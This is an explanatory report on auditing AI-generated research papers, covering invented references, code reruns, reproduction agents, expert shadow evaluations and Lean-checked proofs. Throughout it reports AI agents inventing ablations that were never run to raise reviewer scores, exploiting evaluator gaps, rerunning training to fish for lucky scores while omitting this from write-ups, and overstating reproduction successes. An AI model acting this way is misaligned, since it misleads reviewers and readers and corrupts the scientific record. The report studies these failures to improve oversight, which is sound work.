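Li and colleagues also found that the LLM reviewers scored papers about failures, such as studies of bias or of attacks on models, between 0.31 and 0.48 points lower than papers that proposed new methods and had received the same scores from human reviewers. An AI scientist system that revises its drafts to score higher with such a reviewer has an incentive to turn a negative result into a positive one.

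## Audits of papers against their code, runs and references

A reviewer judges whether the evidence in a paper supports its claims, while an auditor checks each claim against the code, runs or references behind it. If a paper reports 91% accuracy, the auditor finds the run that produced the number. If it describes a penalty on a network's hidden states, the auditor reads the code to see where the penalty acts, and if it credits an earlier paper with a finding, the auditor reads that paper. Audits are slower than reviews and need materials that reviewers often lack, but their results don't depend on how convincing the paper is.

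### Invented ablations in Jr. AI Scientist's papers

AI scientist systems that revise their drafts to satisfy an LLM reviewer can invent experiments. Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2025) report in *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* that this happened while they were building a system at the University of Tokyo. When the LLM reviewer commented that a draft lacked thorough ablation studies, the writing agent often added ablations that it had never run, and the review score went up. Explicitly telling the agent not to invent results did not stop this. Giving it a structured summary of every real experiment, with its settings and outcome, helped more but did not prevent every invention.

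Jr. AI Scientist works roughly as a new research student would. A person gives it one published paper with its code. The system proposes an improvement, edits the code until the results beat the original, runs ablations and writes a paper. Miyai and colleagues tried it on three published methods, two of which came from members of their own team. They generated six papers for each method and chose the best one after examining the text, results and code. They then checked the three chosen papers against the code and result files.

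None of the three papers cited a non-existent work or involved training on test data. But two described supporting experiments that never took place, in the ablations and analysis, where readers look less closely than at the main results. One paper described a step that existed in the code only as an unused option. Two drew conclusions that their figures didn't support. Some references were irrelevant because the system had read only the abstracts of the papers it added as citations.

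DeepReviewer, an LLM reviewer, gave the three papers an average of 5.75 out of 10, while papers from five other systems averaged between 2.75 and 4.50. For one of the three methods, the chosen paper scored 6 and some of the rejected ones scored 6.25 and 6.50. The team read those higher-scoring papers and found more invented numbers and claims. Miyai and colleagues conclude that review scores alone are insufficient, because an LLM reviewer that sees only the manuscript cannot compare the text with the results. A handful of papers can't establish that inventions generally raise scores, but the episode with the ablations shows how they can.

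The developers audited their own system, though they report its faults in unusual detail. They audited only the best of every six papers, so a typical paper was probably worse. The system ran on Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, and newer agents may fabricate less.

The finding matters for NeurIPS because reviewers there routinely ask for ablations, and authors can report new results in their response. An author who passes such a request to an AI scientist system could get a plausible table within minutes, and the reviewer would have no way to tell whether the experiments were run.

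### ScientistOne and an audit of 75 papers

*ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) presents a four-step Google Cloud system that records the evidence for each claim before it writes the paper.

1. Agents retrieve papers from a scholarly database and read up to 100 of them in full, so every reference has a retrieval record.
2. Other agents write and test solutions in parallel. The system discards solutions flagged for breaking the task's rules, chooses the best of the rest and runs ablations on it.
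3. The writing agent drafts an outline in which every factual claim carries a tag that points to a line in the experiment log, a score file, a reference or an ablation result. A program checks that each target exists and that the main score matches the best run, and a language model looks for exaggeration and unfair comparisons.
4. The system turns the outline into a full paper, checks the claims against their sources again, and corrects or removes those that fail.

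In 15 of the system's papers, 627 of 639 numerical claims were within 5% of the value in the log line cited for them. Most of the 12 mismatches were false alarms, such as the "80" in "80GB GPU".

Meng and colleagues then audited ScientistOne and four rival systems. All five systems used Gemini 3.1 Pro, and each wrote three papers on each of five optimization problems from computer systems research, such as finding the cheapest way to copy data between cloud regions. The researchers reran the submitted code to see whether it produced the reported score, and looked up every reference in scholarly databases. Panels of LLM judges decided by majority vote whether the code broke the task's rules and whether it matched the paper's method section. The LLM reviewer ScholarPeer also scored the papers from 1 to 4 for clarity and soundness.

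| System | Score reproduced | Broke task rules | References not found | Method matched code | Clarity | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist-v2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 | 3.1 | 1.7 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 | 3.1 | 1.9 |
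| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 | 3.0 | 2.3 |

(The score check covers 12 papers per system because scores on one of the five problems depend on the speed of the hardware.)

The failures had different causes. In four of The AI Scientist-v2's seven score failures, the writing model had taken its number from a different experiment. In one, the submitted code scored 22.79 and the paper reported 25.39. Meng and colleagues call this cherry-picking, but one of the four papers reported a worse score than the real one, so some of these may have been mix-ups. Several of AutoResearchClaw's failures were packaging errors, in which the submitted code was missing helper files it needed. Another of its papers reported a score of 1,538,006.69 on a problem whose scores run from 0 to 1. The paper defined its own measure and used it consistently, so a reader who didn't know the benchmark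 could easily have missed the mistake.

Meng and colleagues are judging their own system on properties they designed it to have. They also had to adapt the competing systems to problems those systems weren't built for. They warn against comparing The AI Scientist-v2 with the others on task rules and method descriptions, because much of its poor performance there came from this mismatch. People confirmed the flagged failures in scores, rules and references, but nobody systematically checked the cases that passed.

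The audit missed at least one violation by ScientistOne. On a problem about arranging tables so that a language model can reuse cached text, ScientistOne's code moved values between columns, which raises the score without being detected by the benchmark's evaluator. Only one of the five LLM judges flagged this, so the violation does not appear in the results table, though Meng and colleagues disclose it in an appendix. The judges did count the same violation against AI-Researcher. With consistent counting, both systems would have one violation.

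### Clear papers with unsound research

Every system in this audit had a higher average score for clarity (2.5 to 3.1) than for soundness (1.1 to 2.3). DeepScientist shared the highest clarity score although a fifth of its references could not be found, and ScientistOne scored slightly lower on clarity than three systems that did far worse in the audit. Clarity scores therefore seem almost useless for judging whether the claims in AI-generated papers are true.

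The soundness scores did better, ranking the five systems in the same order as the check of method sections against code, except that the check had a tie. This is some evidence that a reader of the paper can detect unsound work, though five systems is a very small sample. ScholarPeer most often criticized papers for lacking comparisons with published methods and tests on complete systems. These gaps are visible in a PDF and are not among the faults that the audit looked for.

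Human reviewers might also have scored the papers differently. Several people helped build both ScientistOne and ScholarPeer, which ran on the same family of models as the systems whose papers it scored. ScholarPeer's scores also varied widely between repeated attempts at the same problem. On one problem, ScientistOne's three papers received overall scores of 1, 3 and 8 out of 10.

### Invented references at NeurIPS and ICLR

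Checking whether references exist is the easiest kind of audit, since it requires neither code nor logs. GPTZero, which sells a tool for this purpose, scanned 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025. In *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, Shmatko, Adam and colleagues list 100 confirmed hallucinations in just over 50 papers, about 1% of those scanned. At least three reviewers had read each paper.

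Some of the references blended details from several real papers, as Fortune (2026) reported, and would fool most readers. Others are easy to spot, including one that lists its authors as "John Doe and Jane Smith", two by "Firstname Lastname and Others", and at least three with preprint numbers ending in "XXXX". One paper contains at least 13 of the hundred. But the list also includes milder errors that a person could easily make, such as citing a real paper with two authors missing, an extra one added and the wrong conference.

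GPTZero had earlier scanned 300 papers under review at ICLR 2026 and found at least one invented reference in 50 of them. Three to five reviewers had already read each of these papers, and most had missed the invented references. Some of the papers had average ratings of 8 out of 10.

ICLR also ran its own check, using software that looked up each reference in several databases and on the web (ICLR, 2026). The software raised many false alarms, for example when authors had translated a foreign title into English. Area chairs therefore examined the flagged references and program chairs then checked them again, so at least three people looked at each flagged paper. ICLR rejected every paper confirmed to contain invented references without further review, subject to appeal, because it treats them as a violation of its Code of Ethics.

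ICLR rejected 779 of 19,525 submissions (4.0%) for breaking its rules, including breaches unrelated to references. That is far below the 17% in GPTZero's scan of 300 papers. Perhaps those papers were not typical, or authors withdrew many of the affected papers before a decision. ICLR may also have used a stricter definition of an invented reference, or missed some cases.

Invented references became much more common in 2025. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined all papers from three language-processing conferences, ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, in 2024 and 2025, and found nearly 300 with at least one invented reference, half of them from EMNLP 2025. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that the share of affected papers at these conferences rose from 0.28% to 2.59% in a year. While checking the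 final versions of papers accepted for 2026, ACL found some with invented references and withdrew their acceptances. Across 2.5 million papers in four large repositories, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) conservatively estimates 146,932 invented references in 2025, and finds that journals and preprint moderators catch only a fraction of them.

Judging by these numbers, reviewers probably seldom look at the reference list. Searching for a title takes less than a minute, and a placeholder such as "Firstname Lastname" is recognizable without a search. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) adds that NeurIPS reviewers are experts in the systems that produce such references. If three of them overlook a placeholder name, they are unlikely to have checked whether the code matches the method section. However, audits of accepted papers count only the cases reviewers missed, and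 reviewers may have caught many others. NeurIPS doesn't require them to look up references, and one false entry in a list of sixty rarely affects the main result.

Invented citations may also be a temporary problem. In 2023, researchers found that 55% of the citations GPT-3.5 produced in short literature reviews were fake. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, sent the same prompts to GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 and found that they rarely invent citations, though some other recent models still do. As models invent fewer citations, a clean reference list will become weaker evidence that somebody checked the paper. In the ScientistOne audit, The AI Scientist-v2 already had no invented references, yet fewer than half of its scores could be reproduced.

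A real reference that doesn't support the sentence citing it is harder to detect than a made-up one, because someone, or some model, has to read the cited paper. Neither Meng and colleagues, in their audit, nor the organisers of Agents4Science checked for this.

### What developers release

An auditor needs code to check a method description, and usually needs logs to check how a result was selected. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* recorded what the developers of 24 research systems had made public.

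| Released or disclosed | Systems | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 20 | 83% |
| Prompts | 17 | 71% |
| How results were selected | 16 | 67% |
| Random seeds or trace logs | 9 | 38% |
| Any method of checking novelty | 9 | 38% |

At least one of the nine systems in the fourth row released seeds but no trace logs, so at most eight released trace logs. The survey includes five systems from or close to the physical sciences. Without them, 42% (8 of 19) released seeds or logs.

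One person labelled the systems after reading each paper in full, along with its released code where available. A second person then labelled ten randomly chosen systems on four of the survey's dimensions, using only the abstracts. The two agreed on 90% of the labels for released artifacts, but on only 60% each for novelty checks and result selection, and 50% for how autonomous the system was.

These figures are difficult to interpret because abstracts rarely mention how a system checks novelty, so the second coder may have disagreed only because the information was missing. With ten systems, a single disagreement also moves the result by ten points. The gap between code and logs is probably real, because it is large and the artifact labels are fairly straightforward, but the 38% for novelty checks is much less certain.

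The researchers also did not test whether the released code runs. They turned the gaps they found into a reporting checklist for authors. Their figures cover what developers publish about their systems, and someone who uses such a system to write a NeurIPS paper may release less.

### Faults that a rerun catches and faults that it repeats

If a paper's code has been released without logs, the obvious way to audit the paper is to rerun the code. A rerun exposes differences between the reported and actual results, such as a score copied from another experiment. It also shows when a result depends on undisclosed settings. One of The AI Scientist-v2's programs scored 26.26 with its tuning on and 22.34 when Meng and colleagues ran it with the default parameters.

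Rerunning a paper's code can't expose a fault in the code itself. Jr. AI Scientist gives an example from out-of-distribution detection, in which a model has to tell images of familiar classes from images of anything else. Test code in this field usually feeds the model all the familiar images first, in batches, and then all the unfamiliar ones. The agent repeatedly wrote methods that adjusted each image's score using statistics from its batch. Since every batch contained only one kind of image, the adjustment depended on the right answer, and the method looked better than it was every time the code ran.

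Miyai and colleagues report that an expert would recognise this mistake immediately, and they expect it to persist even as coding agents improve. They may be too pessimistic, since the models Ebadian and colleagues tested in 2026 could often pick out a flawed experiment when given a sound one alongside it.

| Fault | What happens in a rerun | What else would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| The score came from another experiment | The score differs | Result files |
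| The release lacks necessary files | The code crashes | A list of the files it needs |
| An ablation never took place | There is usually no script to run | Result files or trace logs |
| The method uses test data or sorted batches | The score is the same | Expert reading of the code, or a replication |
| The code exploits a gap in the evaluator | The score is the same | Comparison of the code with the task's rules |
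| The paper describes a different algorithm | The score is the same | Comparison of the code with the method section |
| The result is the luckiest of many | The score is the same if the seed is fixed | Trace logs, new test data or a process rerun |

A paper's score can be reproducible even when the paper misdescribes its method. When Meng and colleagues reran the code for one of AutoResearchClaw's papers, the result was within 3% of the reported score. But the paper described a fast method for estimating costs and a particular way of spacing out transactions, and the code contained neither, so a reader who followed the description would have built a different method.

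### Whether agents can reproduce published results

Few reviewers have time to rerun experiments, so it would help if AI agents could. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025. Of the experiments that supported each paper's central claim, it chose the one that needed the least computing, and it fixed the target number, tolerance and computing limit in advance. One target was an accuracy of 79.42% on a set of satellite images. The agent received the paper, whatever its authors had released, and access to GPUs.

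| What the authors released | Papers | Reproduced by the best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | 34 | 14 (41%) |
| Code and data, but no trained model | 33 | 9 (27%) |
| No code, though the data are public | 33 | 5 (15%) |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash did best in the first two groups and Muse Spark 1.2 in the third. Together, the four agents succeeded in 73 of 400 attempts. A separate model, Claude Sonnet 5, judged the attempts from their logs and output files, and its verdicts on success matched those of human graders fairly well (F1 of 0.82).

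The agents' own reports were much less reliable. They claimed 128 successes, and one agent claimed 43 when the grader confirmed only 10. Reviewers should therefore see the run before accepting an agent's claim that a paper's results reproduce.

Failed attempts used on average only 29% of their budget, so computing power was not the main obstacle. The most common error, made in 63 attempts, was writing the whole method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. In nine attempts, the agent reported a number from the authors' files instead of measuring one.

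In another 76 attempts, the agent ran the right experiment but got a result outside the tolerance. Salunkhe and colleagues did not have people reproduce the same papers, so they can't tell whether the agent made a mistake, the random seed or hardware shifted the result, or the paper was wrong. For seven papers, a setting in the released files differed from the one in the text. A failed attempt by an agent is therefore weak evidence against a paper. The organisers of the ICML 2026 Open Reproductions challenge, in which agents tried to reproduce ICML papers, sensibly rechecked every claimed refutation.

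RECLAIM's results are worse than those on CORE-Bench, an older test in which agents rerun released code. Salunkhe and colleagues report that recent models score near the maximum on CORE-Bench. However, CORE-Bench includes only papers whose results are known to be reproducible from their code, while RECLAIM takes releases as the authors left them. PaperBench is closer to RECLAIM's hardest group because agents must rebuild 20 ICML papers without the authors' code, but its detailed rubric gives credit for partial work. In an earlier effort, human researchers reproduced 162 of 255 papers (64%) without the authors' code, though they had no such fixed budget.

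Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of their cost, so 41% is not the best agents could do in 2026. Each agent also tried each paper only once.

The attempts cost $12.21 each on average. One attempt on each of the 21,575 submissions to NeurIPS 2025 would therefore cost about $263,000, although the real figure would be higher because RECLAIM excludes very expensive experiments. A conference could plausibly afford this. At current success rates, it could count a confirmed reproduction in a paper's favour but would have to ignore most failures. Even a confirmed reproduction would not reveal faults that the rerun repeats.

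### The reproducibility track at NeurIPS 2026

Joelle Pineau started the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge in 2018. Early participants, many of them students, picked a published paper, tried to reproduce it and reported what happened. The challenge became an official NeurIPS track in 2026, with presentations at the December conference in Sydney (NeurIPS, *MLRC 2026*).

The track responds to a problem with the review criteria. A careful reproduction tends to score badly on originality because it proposes no new method and sets no record. Researchers have therefore had little reason to spend months on one. Under the track's rules, a well-documented failure to reproduce a result counts as much as a confirmation. NeurIPS also treats reproducibility as a matter of degree, and particularly wants studies that test specific claims in new settings.

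NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* covers work published at leading machine-learning venues since 2025, and explicitly includes automated replication and the reproducibility of AI agents. A study of how often an AI scientist system reaches the same finding when rerun on the same question seems to fit, which would make this the conference's first call well suited to such studies.

To enter the NeurIPS track for reproducibility papers, a study must first be accepted by *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, a journal with open reviews. The track's committee then checks mainly that the study fits the scope. NeurIPS strongly recommends releasing the code but does not require it, even for papers about reproducibility. Because the track covers only published work, its results come too late to help reviewers decide whether to accept the original paper.

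## Judgement by original authors and by proof checkers

An audit can show that every number in a paper came from a real run, but not that the experiments were a good way to answer the question. Researchers who have spent months on the same question are better placed to judge that. Mathematical results can be tested even more strictly, because a computer can check every step of a proof.

### Two shadow evaluations

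In a *shadow evaluation*, an AI system works on the central question of an unpublished paper, and the paper's authors grade the result. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues introduced the method in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* The system can't look up the answer or remember it from training, and the graders know the question far better than most conference reviewers would.

They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The Personas paper was about whether researchers can break a language model's personality down into traits and control each one by changing the model's weights. The TabPFN paper was about models that make predictions from tables, such as medical or financial records. These models lose accuracy without warning when new data differ from the examples they were given. The task was to design an alarm that uses something specific to this kind of model to detect harmful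 changes in the data while ignoring harmless ones.

Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, including a one-day extension, $3,000 of model credits, further credits for GPUs, and full web access. It could send drafts to three outside AI reviewing tools and to a subagent that saw only the PDF and a NeurIPS review form. The researchers gave no hints about either question, but they fixed a software bug during the runs and asked both agents for a more readable rewrite at the end.

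David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute reviewed the agent's Personas paper, and Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto reviewed its TabPFN paper. Both used the NeurIPS form and clearly rejected the work.

| | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2 | 1 |
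| Confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

### What the criteria caught

The most serious faults were visible in the PDFs. The TabPFN agent had tried several signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could. Nguyen called this a "proof by example" fallacy and gave the paper the lowest score for quality. The agent recommended an alarm based only on the model's predictions, but its performance fell from 0.76 on artificial data to 0.60 on real data. (The measure, AUROC, is the chance that the alarm ranks a random harmful change above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5.)

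On quality, Africa's main objection was to how the Personas agent measured traits. The agent trained the model on text typical of a trait, then counted how many of the model's words were on a list of words typical of that trait. A model that had only picked up the vocabulary would score well. The agent had also chosen its five main traits by hand, and the results did not hold up when it expanded the set to ten.

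The low clarity scores contrast with the ScientistOne audit, in which the LLM reviewer scored every system higher for clarity than for soundness. Africa found the Personas paper "dense and heavily hedged", with a diagram as its only figure. Nguyen could not tell which details of the TabPFN paper mattered. Both papers were fluent, and the agents had already rewritten them for readability. Human experts may be harder to please on clarity than an LLM reviewer, which has no trouble reading ten dense pages.

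An ordinary reviewer might have noticed many of the same problems, since the agents' own AI reviewer found them from the PDF alone. It objected to the hand-picked traits and pointed out that failing with six statistics does not prove that nothing works. However, it listed these objections among many minor ones and usually recommended a weak reject. Kirgis and colleagues caution that both papers were bad, so they can't tell whether the AI reviewer recognises quality or rejects everything.

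The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, one of the outside tools, recommended accepting early drafts from two projects. It also accepted most of ScientistTwo's papers. Its approval now looks like weaker evidence for those papers, though the sample is small and the drafts changed afterwards.

### What took logs or months of experience

Kirgis and colleagues used the agents' logs to identify five ways the projects went wrong. A reviewer could have seen only some of the consequences.

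| Failure | What happened | Visible in the PDF |
|---|---|---|
| Poor judgement of what is publishable | The agents tested their ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets | The weak data |
| Uncreative responses to problems | They met criticism of the design with caveats and narrower claims | The caveats, but not the criticism |
| Little backtracking | The TabPFN agent dropped six approaches within 14 hours and never started afresh | That several approaches failed, but not how quickly the agent gave up |
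| Poor sense of time and budget | Both agents left more than half of their model credits unspent | Nothing |
| Drift from instructions | Both exceeded the page limit, and one never used its paid review | The page limit |

The NeurIPS criteria cover few of these failures directly, which is reasonable for some of them. A good paper is still good if its author used only a third of the budget. But when a paper reports a negative result, it matters how soon the agent gave up, because the claim that nothing works depends on how thoroughly the agent searched. The Personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five, which gives anyone who reads the log good reason to trust its conclusions less.

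The logs also contained evidence in the agents' favour. Subagents invented or misdescribed results five times, and each time the main agent caught the problem before it reached the final paper. Africa had written that the results looked like the product of "post hoc choices". The logs showed no hidden experiments, but this doesn't fully resolve the complaint, because an agent can choose its traits and measures after seeing the results without hiding anything.

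Other faults could be noticed only with knowledge of the field. Nguyen recognised the recommended alarm as either one existing method or part of another, but the main text and the appendix described it differently, so it was hard to tell which. Nguyen had also worked with the signals the agent tested and already knew that they don't work, so the negative result was probably right but unsurprising. NeurIPS requires a Negative Results paper to contradict a widespread belief, which would disqualify this one, but only if the reviewer knew what specialists believed.

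Africa also said that the agent had missed the point of the original project, a remark that would not normally go in a review. The human team wanted a map of personalities that developers could search when training future models. The agent measured the geometry of a few traits and found no use for it. NeurIPS reviewers can penalise this under significance, and Africa did so by asking what the method made possible. But a reviewer who had not worked on the question would know less about what was missing.

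The original authors also noticed strengths, finding the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. Africa was interested in a finding about emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers makes it misbehave more widely. When the agent trained a model only on the style of such answers, the wider misbehaviour did not appear.

### How much weight two rejections can bear

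The graders knew that an AI system had written the papers, and each had already answered the question in a different way. Either fact could have made them harsher. They are also coauthors of the study, and Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of its core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. The graders did not blindly review a human paper on the same question, so we don't know how they would have scored a competent rival team.

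Still, bias is unlikely to explain the result. The agents' AI reviewer had no competing paper and never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. Both papers also ran onto a tenth page, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review. More time would probably not have helped much, since the agents did not use all the time they had.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN project with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, running in its own software, Codex. This agent did find a dataset with real changes, but it again ran experiments too small to support a conclusion and contributed nothing new. It mismanaged its budget in the opposite way, spending all $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left.

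Two questions are too few to show how often AI systems produce publishable research, and that rate is changing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes fast progress in public models, and Kirgis and colleagues plan further tests with newer ones. The evidence about the criteria should stay relevant for longer. The NeurIPS form was adequate for reviewers who knew the question to identify what was wrong and reach a clear verdict. But NeurIPS has more than 20,000 submissions and can't find such a reviewer for each of them.

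### Epoch AI's comparison with a known method

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, used a measured result instead of an expert grader. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe a test in which agents had to invent a way of training language models. A human team had already done this in a recent paper that the models had not seen, so Epoch could compare the agents' gains with the team's.

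The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), comes from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026). In reinforcement learning for code or mathematics, a model usually learns from one score per attempt, which contains little information about where the attempt went wrong. SDPO also turns written feedback, such as error messages, into a more detailed training signal, without a separate teacher model.

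Epoch gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But the method slowed training, and the figure fell to 15% when Owen and Bye compared scores at similar training times and excluded improvements that broke the spirit of the task. Even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance at all. Kirgis and colleagues had left Fable 5 out of their study because Anthropic deliberately limits its abilities in frontier AI research, so it may be a poor guide to what a model of its generation could do.

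Both agents' write-ups made the results look better than they were. When the agents stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a higher score. Fable 5 described its reruns in its working notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some measures, and Sol's write-up did not mention its own. The agents also wrote at length about mechanisms that did little, and barely credited the work those mechanisms came from.

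Owen and Bye observe that the write-ups were not directly untrue. This makes the problem hard for a NeurIPS reviewer to catch, because the claims matched the reported numbers. The reruns were post-hoc selection, and the checklist would at most have required the authors to disclose the extra computing. The exaggerated novelty is easier to catch, because a reviewer who knew the literature could see that the write-ups barely credited it.

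Later models made the test harder to interpret. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score, but its training data probably included the SDPO paper. It built its method from a partial version of SDPO without mentioning SDPO, though its logs show that it had searched the starting code for that name. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. Epoch also gave Fable 5 the paper's text, and none of these attempts matched the original result. If Astra's write-up had reached a conference, a specialist would probably have recognised the method, but only the log could have shown that Astra hadn't rediscovered it independently.

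GPT-5.6 Sol behaved differently in the two studies. In the TabPFN repeat, where its task was to write a good paper, it registered its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative result. In Epoch's test, where its task was to beat a score, it inflated the score and did not disclose how. This is only one project of each kind, so the difference may be chance. But it fits the earlier evidence that agents look for flattering results when the task rewards them, and it means a model's good conduct in one project is weak evidence of how it will behave in the next.

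### What Lean guarantees

A formal proof avoids most of these difficulties. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) defines it as a proof that has been exhaustively checked down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. The check takes so many steps that people generally leave it to a computer.

The most popular proof checker among mathematicians is Lean, a programming language that dates from 2013. An author writes the definitions, the statement of the theorem and the proof as code. Lean then checks that each step follows from what came before. According to de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, the part that does the checking, called the kernel, is deliberately small, so there is little code to trust. Anyone can also export the proof and check it with separate software, which protects against bugs in Lean itself.

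If a proof checker accepts a proof, the stated theorem is true, whether the author was a professor, a student or a language model, and whether or not the author was honest. This solves what the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls a "trust bottleneck": no mathematician can personally verify every result their work depends on.

Formalising a proof (rewriting it in a language such as Lean) took too long for most papers until AI recently made it faster. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can follow to verify their results. NeurIPS doesn't expect reviewers of theory papers to verify every line, but authors can now use Lean to do this.

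### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematical problems. A day later it withdrew three over a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The error broke the argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. A reviewer assigned only one of the dependent manuscripts could have checked that manuscript's reasoning carefully and still missed the error.

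About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but none of the three withdrawn ones did. Lean catches mistakes that a tired reader overlooks, such as a wrong sign. In February, OpenAI had already shared a model's attempts at ten research-level problems in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), noting that correctness in such specialised work is "hard to establish without expert review". There are not enough experts to review 722 manuscripts quickly.

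OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The release therefore covers about 9% of them. In experimental work, reporting only the best 9% of attempts would be serious post-hoc selection. When proofs have been checked, the failures on the other 3,600 or so problems are evidence of how capable the model is, but they don't affect whether the published theorems are true.

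### What Lean leaves to readers

Lean proves the theorem as the code states it, which may not be the theorem in the PDF. The blog of the Xena Project, which promotes Lean among mathematicians, gives a simple example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem concerns positive whole numbers. A careless author might write in Lean that for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, with *n* at least 3,

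aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

In Lean, the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this statement is false. Lean will still accept it as well-formed, but will never accept a proof of it.

A mistake that makes the formal theorem too easy to prove is more dangerous, because the checker will then accept the proof. Suppose an author claims that a training method converges for every loss function that meets four conditions. If the formal version of those conditions is so strict that no function meets them all, there can be no counterexample, and Lean will correctly accept a proof even though the theorem applies to no loss function.

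Xena found that, of the 290 theorems with Lean code in OpenAI's release, about 38 (13%) had code that did not even state the paper's main result. One manuscript claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its headline Lean theorem is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered the main results, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed it did.

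Someone who knows Lean can often compare a formal statement with the English one in a few minutes. It takes longer when the definitions are not yet in Mathlib, Lean's main library, which human experts check. A proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, depends on more than 10,000 lines of additional code. The company Axiom has formally proved the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The statement relies on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions in an AI-written library, and Xena had not met anyone who had carefully checked them all. Xena considers the proof itself the best evidence that the statement is right, presumably because an incorrect list would be very hard to prove complete.

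Definitions that nobody has read could become a wider problem if other theorems build on them. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, seven Lean experts (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) support large-scale formalisation but warn that rushing it could do lasting damage.

Somebody also needs enough computing power to run the check. Xena's author could not at first check Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem because its 13 million lines exhausted the computer's memory. The proof compiled after Anthropic lent a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Few reviewers have access to such a machine, but most conference papers would need far less, and NeurIPS could run the check centrally before assigning reviewers.

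Even a correct proof of the intended theorem may be unimportant or impossible to follow. A true theorem about neural networks can be useless if its assumptions rule out every network that people train. A blogger quoted by the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) wrote that most of OpenAI's papers were hard to read, even for experts, and that people would need time to produce enlightening versions. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI maths release* that the mathematicians advising OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion".

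Poor writing is the easier part to fix. The same blogger reported that a colleague had asked Claude for a better version of one of the papers and got one. Peer-reviewed journals have accepted AI-generated proofs from Axiom, and Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) reports that human mathematicians pair the formal proof with an explanation. This division of labour is sensible because Lean has already checked the steps, so the journal's reviewers can concentrate on the explanation and the importance of the result.

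### Why experiments have no equivalent

A program can check parts of an experimental paper, such as whether the references exist, whether each number matches a log, and whether the code reproduces the score, but no existing program can check whether the experiment supports the claim. A Lean proof contains everything needed to establish its theorem. The evidence for a new training method is a limited number of runs on a few datasets, while the claim is usually about other datasets and models that nobody has tried. Even a complete and accurate trace log would not show whether the claim holds for those.

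The two kinds of paper also differ in how much a person has to read. For Axiom's classification theorem, someone has to check the statement and about 5,600 lines of definitions, but can skip the proof, however long it is. In an experiment, a mistake in loading the data, tuning the baseline or calculating the score can invalidate the result, so an auditor can't safely skip any of that code. Some faults are not in the code. When the Personas agent measured a trait by counting words, the program may well have counted correctly, and it took a person to object that vocabulary is a poor measure of personality.

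A system that makes thousands of attempts to satisfy Lean may eventually find a valid proof, and the earlier failures don't weaken it. Thousands of attempts to beat a baseline, however, make a system more likely to find a lucky run, as Epoch's agents did. A reviewer of a theory paper can leave the correctness of a checked proof to Lean and focus on whether the theorem is the intended one and why it matters, but a reviewer of an experimental paper still has to judge soundness.

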